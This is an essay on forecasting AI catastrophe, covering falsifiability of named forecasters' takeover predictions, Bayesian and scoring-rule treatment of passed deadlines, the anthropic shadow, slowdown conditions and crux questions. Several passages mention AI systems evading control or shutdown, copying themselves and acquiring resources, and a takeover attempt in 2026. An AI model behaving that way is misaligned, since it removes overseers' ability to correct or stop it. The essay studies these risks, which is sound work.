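Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton, is the most prominent researcher to dismiss existential risk. In October 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea was "complete B.S." His first reason is that he does not expect scaling up language models to produce human-level AI. In a March 2025 podcast interview, while he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, he said it certainly would not do so within two years. He thinks an intelligent system needs a model of the physical world, which chatbots lack even though house cats have one. He has since left Meta to build such a model.

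His second reason is about safety. He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will build guardrails into AI as they built reliability into jet engines. Hinton's argument about subgoals directly answers the first claim, because it doesn't require the system to want power for its own sake. The second claim depends on whether engineers get to see AI fail safely many times, as they did with jet engines, which is what Yudkowsky and Barnett disagree about.

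Jensen Huang, who heads the chip maker Nvidia, objects to the forecasts themselves. According to Constantin, he said in September 2026 that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that the 10% to 20% was "not grounded on science". *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Huang also called predictions of doom "hurtful". Nvidia earns its money from the AI boom, but that doesn't make him wrong. Hinton has made some bad predictions. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, and hospitals still employ plenty. But that mistake was largely about how a profession would respond to AI, so it is little evidence about whether a superintelligence would be safe. Huang has also said that labs shouldn't release AI they can't control, so he accepts that control can fail.

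Others accept that AI can cause serious harm but reject the idea that it is rebelling. Archer (2026), writing with Nobel Suhendra, takes this position on the 2026 incidents in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*.

### What would embarrass each of them

The table puts the positions in the same form. The last column gives the step where each parts company with its main critics.

| Who | Event | Window | Probability | Condition | Step |
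|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Loss of control to misaligned AIs | A couple of years | More likely than not | No substantial slowdown | 2 |
| Shlegeris | AI takeover | 10 years | About 35% | None | 3 |
| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | "Coming decades" | 10% to 20% | None | 3 |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Everyone dies | None | Near certain | Superintelligence built with present methods | 3 |
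| Erdil | AI beyond any human expert through an intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | About 20% | None | 2 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | AI transforms society | Decades | No figure | None | 4 |
| LeCun | Human-level AI from scaled-up language models | By March 2027 | Almost none | None | 1 |

The table includes the bottom three rows, which aren't forecasts of catastrophe, because the case against an early catastrophe depends on them and people can check them sooner.

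Kokotajlo would have to rethink his date if humans were still doing most AI research at the end of 2029 and the companies had not slowed down. It would be stronger evidence against his forecast if AI took over the research in 2027 and progress continued at its old speed for a year or two, because that would mean the feedback loop didn't work. That outcome would also count against Shlegeris's 35% estimate, to the extent that it depends on fast improvement. No single outcome can refute a 35% chance, but his estimate would look too pessimistic if models became much more capable and their attempts to evade control became rarer and milder, even under tests designed to provoke them.

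Hinton's percentage is almost impossible to prove wrong, because "coming decades" has no end date. His "couple of years" is easier to test. If people in 2030 find AI no stranger or harder to manage than they did in 2026, he will have been wrong about the urgency.

A superintelligence trained with today's methods that people could still correct or switch off would be decisive evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares's view. Weaker evidence could come well before that, if researchers learned to read a model's goals from its internal workings and found, over several generations of models, that the goals were the intended ones. Yudkowsky and Soares's book gives no reason to expect this result, and they could make their position much stronger by saying in advance how much it would lower their estimate.

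Narayanan and Kapoor plan to repeat the open-ended research trials with better models, which will partly test their view. If expert reviewers begin to accept the papers, the chasm is closing, but that wouldn't refute their main claim, which is about institutions. They warned in 2025 that anyone who moved towards their view out of disappointment with GPT-5 might not have understood it, and by the same logic an impressive model doesn't refute it. Fast change in a field where institutions strongly slow adoption would refute it, for instance if AI took over most diagnosis and prescribing in a large country within three years.

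Sarma and colleagues suggest two warning signs for anyone with long timelines: AI that completes software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. According to Redwood, the first had arguably happened by the spring of 2026, at least for projects that are easy to check.

By the end of 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, and AI that can control robots to do simple chores such as folding laundry at roughly human speed. If AI can't do these things by then, even his slower timeline was too fast. If it can, and it also compresses a decade of research into six months, he gave too little weight to the loop. LeCun's two years end earlier, in March 2027. Since he spoke, language-model systems have solved a Millennium Prize Problem, which few people would have expected of a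 machine that understands less than a cat. He can reply that these systems involve much more than scaling, and that they still can't do what a cat does. He never said exactly what would count as human-level, so people may argue about that too.

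## What it shows when the date passes and nothing has happened

In September 2026, Christiano put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control within three years at 15%, so he thought it was much more likely not to happen. If it hasn't happened by 10 November 2029, many people will say he was wrong, but that result should lower our confidence in his estimate only a little, and we can calculate by how much.

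### What one quiet deadline is worth

Take two invented forecasters. Farid gives a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030, and Greta gives 1%. You have no idea which of them understands AI better, so you start at even odds. Then 2030 ends without a catastrophe. If Farid was right, that outcome was 80% likely, and if Greta was right, it was 99% likely. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, says to multiply the odds by the ratio of the two:

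odds on Farid = 1 × 0.80 / 0.99 ≈ 0.81

Odds of 0.81 to 1 are a probability of about 45%, so Farid's estimate has dropped by five points. If he had said 50%, the ratio would have been 0.50/0.99, and his estimate would have dropped to about 34%.

Your own forecast hardly changes. If you had thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right, you would have averaged their numbers and put the probability of a catastrophe at 10.5%. If both repeat their numbers for the next four years, your new average is 9.5%.

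A catastrophe would have changed your view much more. Your confidence in Farid would have risen from 50% to 95%, because he thought a catastrophe 20 times as likely as Greta did. So a pessimist should expect to lose a little credibility most of the time and occasionally gain a lot.

Evidence against a forecaster does accumulate as deadlines pass without the predicted event, if the deadlines are independent. The odds against Farid are just under 20 to 1 after 14 such deadlines and 24 to 1 after 15, but 15 windows of four years take 60 years. If he had said 50% each time, five deadlines would be enough to pass 20 to 1.

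Overlapping windows don't speed this up. Suppose Farid says "20% in the next four years" every January from 2027 to 2031. All five forecasts have come due by the end of 2034, but those eight years contain only two non-overlapping windows. The correct odds against him are therefore 1.5 to 1, rather than the 2.9 to 1 you would get by treating the forecasts as five separate tests. Similarly, if ten people all say 20% for the same four years, their forecasts count as a single test.

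Even windows that don't overlap can depend on each other. Farid might say 20% because he thinks there is a 20% chance that alignment training doesn't work at all, and he expects a catastrophe in the first window if it doesn't. If that window is quiet, he should conclude that the training probably works, and we would learn almost nothing more from the next 14 quiet windows about whether his original 20% was reasonable.

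### Grading the forecasts

Forecasting tournaments usually grade people with a formula, such as the Brier score or the logarithmic score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. For both, lower is better.

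| Forecast | Brier score, nothing happens | Brier score, catastrophe | Log score, nothing happens | Log score, catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.010 | 4.61 |
| 20% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.223 | 1.61 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The logarithmic score is Bayes' rule in another form. When nothing happens, Farid scores 0.213 worse than Greta, and 0.213 is the natural logarithm of 0.99/0.80. Fifteen such gaps add up to 3.2, just above the natural logarithm of 20. The Brier score ranks the forecasters in the same order, but its gaps don't convert into odds.

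Both are proper scoring rules, so on average a forecaster does best by giving their true belief. If the real chance is 20%, Farid's average Brier score is 0.16 and Greta's is 0.196. But four times out of five nothing happens, and in those cases Greta scores better than Farid, and someone who says 0% beats them both.

### Nobody grades an extinction

The averages in the last paragraph use both Brier columns. If the event is extinction, nobody will be alive to use the second column, so people can only ever see scores from cases where extinction didn't happen.

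This breaks the scoring rule. Let q be a forecaster's true belief and p the probability they state. If the forecast gets a grade only when people survive, the expected Brier penalty is (1 − q) × p², which is smallest at p = 0 whatever q is. Someone who privately thinks extinction is 90% likely would get the best score by saying 0%. (A bet on the end of the world has the same flaw.)

A common argument against doomsayers is that doomsday predictions are easy to make but have all proved false. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this argument in a wager with the astronomer Martin Rees about biological disasters, according to their joint account, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021). For predictions of human extinction, this had to be so, because nobody would be alive to make the argument if one had come true. The argument works better against predictions of smaller disasters, which people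 would have survived and recorded.

### The anthropic shadow

Some philosophers go further and argue that our survival makes the past look safer than it was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, worked this out for natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. ("Anthropic" here means "to do with the existence of observers", and has no connection with the company.)

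Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe in the past. It had a probability P of happening, and humans had a probability Q of surviving it if it did. Given that we exist, the chance that it happened is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the formula gives 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. Someone who estimated the danger from how often such events appear in the histories of surviving worlds would get 9%, when the true figure is 50%, or 5.5 times as high. As Q approaches zero, that ratio grows without limit, so Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have "no confidence" in estimates from the historical record for events that would certainly kill everyone. For example, geologists could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that hit within the last million years, because nobody would exist to look for it.

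Ćirković and colleagues concentrate on natural hazards and say it is generally difficult to learn about human-made ones from deep history. They don't extend their argument to AI, though someone could try. If nobody can observe an extinction, anyone who sees a deadline pass will see it pass without one, so perhaps that shouldn't count against Farid at all.

The main objection to the shadow is that survival is itself evidence. Let's go back to their example, but suppose we don't know whether P was 50% or 1%. We look at the geological record and find no catastrophe. That outcome has two parts:

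| | If P was 50% | If P was 1% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| We survive | 55% | 99.1% | 0.55 |
| The record is clean, given that we survive | 90.9% | 99.9% | 0.91 |
| Both | 50% | 99% | 0.51 |

If we take our survival for granted, the clean record is weak evidence that the risk was low, with a ratio of 0.91. If we also count our survival as evidence, the ratio is 0.51 and the anthropic shadow disappears. When Q is zero, both figures in the second row are 100%, so all the evidence is in the first row. The dispute is therefore about whether we may count our survival as evidence.

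The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that observers who use the historical record in this way aren't making a mistake. An older example by the philosopher John Leslie helps show why. A prisoner faces a firing squad, hears the shots and finds that he is alive. He couldn't have observed anything else, but he still has an excellent reason to think the marksmen meant to miss.

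A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that the universe may contain so many planets that a few will escape catastrophe, however dangerous planets are. The inhabitants of those few will look back on a history without catastrophe, so the fact that someone has such a history is not evidence of safety. Philosophers still disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, so the dispute about deep history remains open.

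It matters much less for a forecast with a date. When Farid makes his prediction, you already exist and know which planet you are on. You don't yet know whether you will be alive in 2031, and he and Greta give different answers. If you are alive then, you are in the prisoner's position and should lower your confidence in Farid to 45%, as before.

The shadow also hides only one kind of evidence. In 1983 Rees and Piet Hut argued that particle colliders couldn't destroy the Earth by collapsing the quantum vacuum, because cosmic rays had been causing more violent collisions for billions of years without triggering a collapse. Ćirković and colleagues reject this argument because nobody could have observed such a collapse. But they accept a later argument by Tegmark and Bostrom, who used the ages of planets to put the rate of such events in our galaxy below one in a billion per year. If collapses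 were common, observers would have had time to evolve only on planets that formed early, and the Earth formed rather late.

For AI, the other evidence includes failed attempts. If takeovers sometimes fail, a high-risk world will usually contain some failures, and the survivors can count them. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is evidence of this kind. Four years with no such incidents should reassure you more than four years in which engineers stopped a dozen at the last moment, although a scoring rule gives a forecast the same score in both cases.

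This problem arises only if the predicted event would leave no one to observe it. Most people would survive a global catastrophe as LEAP defines it, and everyone might survive a takeover as Christiano defines it, so people would be left to see that the forecast had come true.

### Warnings that people heeded

A forecaster whose date passes without disaster can say that the warning prevented it. Pinker's list of false alarms includes the "Y2K bug", the fear that computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing their software beforehand. Programmers who did the repairs often say that they prevented a disaster. Sceptics reply that countries which spent much less, such as Italy, also had few serious problems. Comparing countries gives some idea of how much the repairs achieved, but no such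 comparison will be possible if the whole world slows AI development.

How to judge a forecaster fairly after the date passes depends on what they said beforehand. Suppose Farid had given a 20% chance of catastrophe without a treaty and 2% with one, and governments signed the treaty. If no catastrophe happens by the date, the odds favoring him over Greta are multiplied by 0.98/0.99, or about 0.99 (assuming her 1% applies with or without a treaty), so his standing relative to hers barely changes. The absence of a catastrophe after the treaty doesn't confirm that there was any danger without it.

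If Farid mentions the treaty only after the deadline, the excuse is much less convincing, because something that might have reduced the risk happens in any four-year period. A forecaster can avoid the suspicion of making excuses by stating in advance which measures would lower the estimate and by how much.

### Does a six-week delay count as a slowdown?

Several of the forecasts in earlier sections apply only if AI companies don't slow down. Anthropic did slow down, within three weeks of Christiano's first lecture. On 30 November 2026 its head, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.) *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the announcement as the second part of a September essay in which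 Amodei had called for a slowdown.

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei as writing that Anthropic was pausing pretraining to improve its alignment work and the security protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. No incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) notes that the delay applies to pretraining, not to all of the company's research and development.

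Whether this breaks a "no slowdown" condition depends on the wording:

- Christiano gave about 50% for a takeover within three years if developers build AI as fast as they can. Taken literally, that condition has already failed, because one leading developer chose to wait.
- He gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down. Taken literally, that has failed too.
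- Kokotajlo expects people to lose control in a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially. One company waiting six weeks probably isn't enough, although Amodei used the same word for it.

Discarding Christiano's forecasts on these grounds would be silly. He can't have meant that a pause at one company would make them void, and the delay should barely change his numbers. Even if every developer in the world had stopped for six weeks, with no danger during that time and a constant hazard otherwise, his 50% over three years would fall only to about 49%.

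A short delay matters more if the danger is concentrated near the deadline. Suppose that three quarters of the total hazard falls in the last three months of the window. A worldwide six-week delay would push half of that past the deadline, and the 50% would fall to about 35%. The postponed risk would still exist, but it would fall after the date on which people graded the forecast.

To prevent arguments, a forecaster can define the slowdown when making the forecast. The AI Futures Project describes "pacing the frontier" as moderating when AIs above a specified capability level are developed in a given jurisdiction. This is a good start because it names a place and a level. But a condition shouldn't depend only on when the capability arrives. If AI improves more slowly than the forecaster expected, the reason may be that the research was harder than they thought, and the forecast should not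 become void because of the forecaster's own mistake. It is better to define the slowdown by what people do. For example:

> This forecast is void if, before the deadline, the US or Chinese government bans large training runs for six months or more, or if at least two of the three leading US developers each announce pauses in pretraining that add up to 26 weeks or more. A named research group will decide this from public statements.

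Under this wording, Anthropic has used up six of its 26 weeks, and the forecast still applies. The numbers are arbitrary, but anyone can check them. The forecaster could also give several probabilities, such as 50% with less than six months of pauses, 40% with six to 12 months and 25% with more, so that one would apply however much the companies slowed down.

A void forecast can't count for or against the forecaster. If the companies pause for a year and a takeover happens anyway, the forecaster can't cite the 50% estimate as a successful prediction.

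### Good, Vinge and Clifford

Few people have predicted an AI catastrophe by a date that has already passed. The predictions that people now remember as failed warnings were often about something else, as their original wording shows.

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity, including designing better machines. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century, but nobody did. Since Good gave it a chance of more than 50%, the outcome favours a forecaster who had said 1% over him by at least about two to one.

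Good's 1965 prediction that an ultraintelligent machine would be built by 2000 was not a prediction of catastrophe. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* begins by saying that the survival of man depends on building the machine early. Good did see a danger, since he added that it would be the last invention people need make only if it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. He later became more pessimistic. *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, by the documentary maker James Barrat, quotes a 1998 biographical note in which Good suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", and thought that international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. He gave no date for that, so the claim that he wrongly predicted an AI takeover by 2000 combines his 1965 date with his 1998 fear.

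Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, came closer to a dated warning. Vinge (1993) opens *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA symposium that March, by predicting that humans would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence "within thirty years" and that shortly afterwards "the human era will be ended". He counted physical extinction as one possibility and thought there might be worse ones.

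Thirty years from the symposium was March 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old and nothing like a superhuman intelligence. People could reasonably count the opening sentence as wrong, although "the means to create" leaves some room for argument. Vinge knew that enthusiasts had already been promising such machines for 30 years, so to avoid "a relative-time ambiguity" he added that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. It didn't happen before 2005, and there are four years left until 2030. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, which would fall within Vinge's range if he is right.

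Vinge gave no probability, but "surprised" suggests he thought it unlikely that 2030 would pass without superhuman intelligence. If he meant a chance of less than 10%, then reaching 2030 without it would be evidence against him by about ten to one, compared with somebody who gave a 1% chance of its arriving by then. That is far stronger evidence than Farid faces when one deadline passes and nothing has happened, because Vinge's prediction was much more confident.

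The weak part of Vinge's prediction is its loose definition of the event. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, and in one of them, computers become so closely linked to their users that the users may "reasonably be considered superhumanly intelligent". He thought that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get top marks on any written intelligence test. Someone determined to defend the prediction could therefore claim that the event happened years ago.

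He also said that if the singularity was never going to come, computer hardware would start improving more slowly in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design of more complicated chips. Processor clock speeds did stall around then, but chip makers kept raising total performance by doing more calculations in parallel, which suits neural networks well. On the whole, the slowdown that would have counted against his prediction didn't happen.

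Matt Clifford, who was advising the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, on AI, gave a television interview in June 2023 in which he discussed what AI might be able to do within two years. That period ended in June 2025. The Irish Times' *Sunak's AI adviser warns tech could help produce killer weapons* (2023) reported that AI "could have the capability" to be behind advances that kill many humans in two years' time. The technology site Verdict opened its article with the stronger claim that society might have just two years to save the world. The same article reported that Clifford had said many humans, not all, and had put two years at the "bullish end of the spectrum". The IET, a British engineering institution, reports that he later said the headlines did not reflect his views.

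Clifford gave two years as the early end of a range for when a capability might arrive, and he gave no probability. By June 2025 no AI-designed weapon had killed large numbers of people, and a reader who remembered only the headlines would count this as another failed prophecy. But in May 2025, a month before the two years were up, Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. This doesn't prove that Clifford was right about the capability, but his actual statement was much closer to the truth than the prediction people thought he had made.

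### What older AI predictions can tell us

Three cases are too few to judge a whole field. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The predictions varied widely, and the most common was 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and those that had already failed.

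The comparison with non-experts was mistaken. Katja Grace, who later led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, found that Armstrong and Sotala had misread a spreadsheet column about how people reached their predictions as one that marked the experts. They agreed with the correction. The finding of wide disagreement doesn't depend on that column.

Predictions may cluster 15 to 25 years ahead because people pick a date near enough to be interesting and far enough away that nobody will hold them to it. The predictions could also be sincere, since someone who thinks a breakthrough is equally likely every year should keep predicting it the same number of years ahead, as with the rolling windows discussed earlier.

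In either case, the study is about the arrival of AI. It gives us a reason to distrust the dates people predict, including late ones like LEAP's for the Millennium Prize Problems, but it provides very little evidence about how dangerous AI will be once it arrives.

### A bet that was hard to settle

The wager between Rees and Pinker specified an event, a threshold and a deadline, which is almost everything that the vague warnings lack. Rees predicted on Long Bets, a website for public wagers, that one episode of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within a six-month period starting by the end of 2020. Pinker took the other side in 2017, for $400, with the winnings going to charity.

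Then Covid-19 killed far more than a million people. The bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on whether the virus had come from an animal or from a laboratory in Wuhan. In January 2021 most experts thought it had come from an animal, which would have made Pinker the winner. The two men immediately agreed to wait for better evidence. Rees reports that by June the laboratory theory had gained support, and he and Pinker thought the bet might never be settled.

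In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a rule for settling their bet. According to The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had stated that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The list included the World Health Organization, the Chinese agency and Public Health England, which no longer existed. In December 2024 none of the agencies seemed likely to give a probability for either explanation of the pandemic's origin, and Pinker would win if they said nothing. The result therefore depended mostly on whether health agencies would take a public position.

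Pinker told The Spectator that he would probably win the bet, but that he put the chance of a laboratory leak at 60%. In a letter to the magazine, *Betting men*, Pinker (2024) explained that he and Rees had adopted a question from the forecasting site Metaculus because their own bet was too vague to settle. Neither had expected the cause of a disaster to be so unclear. Pinker added that winning the bet did not resolve the scientific question.

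A forecast of deaths from AI could easily run into the same trouble. If a new virus killed a tenth of humanity in 2040, investigators might never find out whether its makers had used an AI system, or whether they could have made it without one. The forecaster therefore needs judges who have agreed beforehand to give an answer, and a rule for cases where they are unsure. For example, the judges could state a probability, and the result could be divided in proportion. If Rees and Pinker had done this with Pinker's own figure, Rees's charity would have received $240 of the $400.

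## Testing forecasters on questions that resolve sooner

Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough for the result to be useful, but the people who made it have often forecast nearer events too. If Farid, who gave a 20% chance of catastrophe, did much better on 40 questions about 2025 than Greta, who gave 1%, that would be a reason to take his 20% more seriously. Researchers have tried this kind of comparison, and have also looked for questions that resolve soon and whose answers should change the minds of people like Farid or Greta.

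### What the 2022 forecasters got right and wrong

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at about 2%, and AI experts put it at 12%. The tournament had 172 questions. By mid-2025, 38 of them had answers, covering AI, clean energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the results.

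Both groups underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
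| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold medal by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

The superforecasters had expected the gold medal in 2035 and the experts in 2030.

Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, expecting faster progress than occurred, and the experts' error was larger. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on climate technology.

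Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been around the 3rd percentile among participants.

But individual forecasters did no better than two mechanical rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. That may have been enough to beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat the trend rule.

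### Why the scores don't favour either side

The institute then divided participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their views on the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the long-run risks participants gave were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Someone with no opinion of their own can therefore learn almost nothing from the accuracy scores about whose long-run forecasts to believe.

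Skill may still matter, because luck has a large effect on anyone's score over 38 questions and would hide a modest correlation. The questions also covered little of what experts disagree about. Of the four disputed steps, benchmark results bear mainly on when very capable AI will arrive, so someone could have predicted every benchmark correctly and still be badly wrong about whether people can keep such AI safe.

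The four AI results still count against the superforecasters. By Bayes' rule, each one favours the experts' view of AI progress by the ratio in the last column. If the outcomes were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. The real figure is much lower because better language models contributed to all four outcomes, but the results still give a reader reason to trust the experts more on the pace of AI.

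Superforecasters could accept that they were wrong about the pace of AI progress without changing their view of the danger much. Even when they had to assume AGI by 2070, their median estimate of the chance of human extinction rose only to 1%, well below the experts' estimate.

The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030 and will test forecasts made about eight years ahead instead of three. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists, so the answer depends on one man's opinion. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one. Other questions cover spending on computing and the share of people in rich countries who work or are looking for work, which may show whether AI is changing the economy as well as passing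 tests. The institute can then also check whether people who forecast well over three years also do so over eight.

### How well people forecast decades ahead

Eight years is far short of 78. Most research on forecasting skill covers political questions that resolve within two years, and little covers longer periods.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, reviewed old forecasts that looked at least ten years ahead in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), including one about data storage that nobody could score. He concluded that it is hard to learn much from them. Many are too vague to judge. Others are precise, but the information needed to check them is secret or missing, or the agency that used to measure the quantity has stopped. Few of the forecasters gave probabilities, and there is usually no simple rule to compare their forecasts with, so nobody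 can tell whether a correct forecast was difficult or obvious. It is also rarely clear that the forecasters had much reason to try to be accurate.

Better evidence comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. Experts gave probabilities for events over the following five, 10 and 25 years, and Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored them decades later in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2024). The researchers chose questions about things that rarely change, to give the forecasters a reasonable chance of being right. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. On some questions, even the experts' 25-year forecasts were more accurate than forecasts that extended past rates, though much less accurate than experts' forecasts over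 two years or less.

So long-range forecasting isn't hopeless, and knowing a subject can help. But a nuclear weapons programme takes many years and leaves traces that specialists can follow, while AI has repeatedly surprised specialists within three years. If accuracy falls this much for slow changes over 25 years, it probably falls further for AI over 75 years.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

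A forecaster's track record is indirect evidence. A question that resolves soon, and whose answer both sides agree would matter, would be more useful. People in this field call such a question a crux. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an organised search for cruxes, conducted as part of the study whose two groups ended up at 20% and 0.12%.

In April and May 2023, 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and meeting in pairs on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. The worried group's forecast started at 25% and the sceptics' at 0.10%, and the two converged only slightly. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts gave the public and political response to AI that spring as the reason,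 rather than the arguments.

The event was narrower than existential catastrophe as earlier sections define it. It meant extinction, or a collapse that left fewer than a million people or almost no economy for a million years. A takeover that left most people alive wouldn't count. But the narrow definition explains little of the gap between the groups, because they also disagreed about whether AI would kill more than 60% of people within a five-year period before 2100. The worried group's median probability was 32% and the sceptics' was 1%.

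Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for deciding questions, nearly all resolving by 2030. They turned the best into 33 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each question, then chose four to work on for an hour each. For every question, they estimated the probability of a yes and how likely they would then think a catastrophe was. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the corresponding estimate for a no.

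They then calculated the value of each question, meaning how much a person should expect to learn from the answer:

value = P(yes) × D(risk if yes, risk now) + P(no) × D(risk if no, risk now)

D(a, b) = a × log(a/b) + (1 − a) × log((1 − a)/(1 − b))

D is how much a forecaster's logarithmic score improves, on average, if they say a instead of b and a is right. In the study's example, Alice puts the risk at 20% and sees a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. If it does, her estimate rises to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate falls to 15.7%. With natural logarithms, the question is worth 0.35 × 0.0184 + 0.65 × 0.0061, or about 0.0104. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would be worth 0.50. The question is worth about 2% of that, which made it one of the better ones.

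A question has little value if its answer is nearly certain, or if the forecaster wouldn't care about it. The table gives median answers for some of the 2030 questions. (Each figure may come from a different person, so the rows needn't be consistent.)

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no | Sceptics: chance of yes | Risk if yes | Risk if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
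| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster gives AI extinction by 2100 at least 5% | 30% | 28% | 16.7% | 5% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.12% |
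| US economic growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Each group would learn most from hearing that the people it already trusts had changed their minds. The sceptics wouldn't change their risk estimates at all if leading alignment researchers became less worried. Two of the five named researchers are Christiano and Soares, and neither sounds less worried in 2026. The median person in either group would learn nothing from economic growth, a favourite subject in arguments about AI, and not much more from mathematics. The sceptics gave AI a 20% chance of solving novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the worried group gave it 10%, but neither group would change its risk estimate much if it happened.

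### Why the best question closes so little of the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured how much the answer to each question should narrow the gap between a sceptic's forecast and a worried person's. The question that scored best asked whether evaluators such as METR would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The researchers illustrate this with two participants under the aliases Blake, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.2%, and Yael, who put it at 22.9%.

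If evaluators find these abilities, Blake's forecast moves to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, which widens the gap between them to about 30 points. If evaluators don't find them, Yael's forecast drops to 19.4%, Blake's barely moves, and the gap shrinks to about 19 points. Blake puts the chance that evaluators will find the abilities at 15% and Yael puts it at 31.5%, which the study combines into 22%. The expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than at the start. On the study's logarithmic scale, the reduction is 5.35%.

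So the best available question would bring their views closer together mainly if it resolved "no", because Yael would worry a little less as years passed without models gaining the dangerous abilities. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face doesn't resolve the question "yes", because an evaluator must conclude that models have all three abilities.

The reduction is so small for several reasons. Most of the period to 2100 comes after 2030. The sceptics' low forecasts also limit how much they can expect to move, since today's forecast has to equal the average of the forecasts they might hold later. Someone at 0.1%, for example, can't think there is more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or above. If a single question were likely to settle the disagreement, the two sides would probably already be closer.

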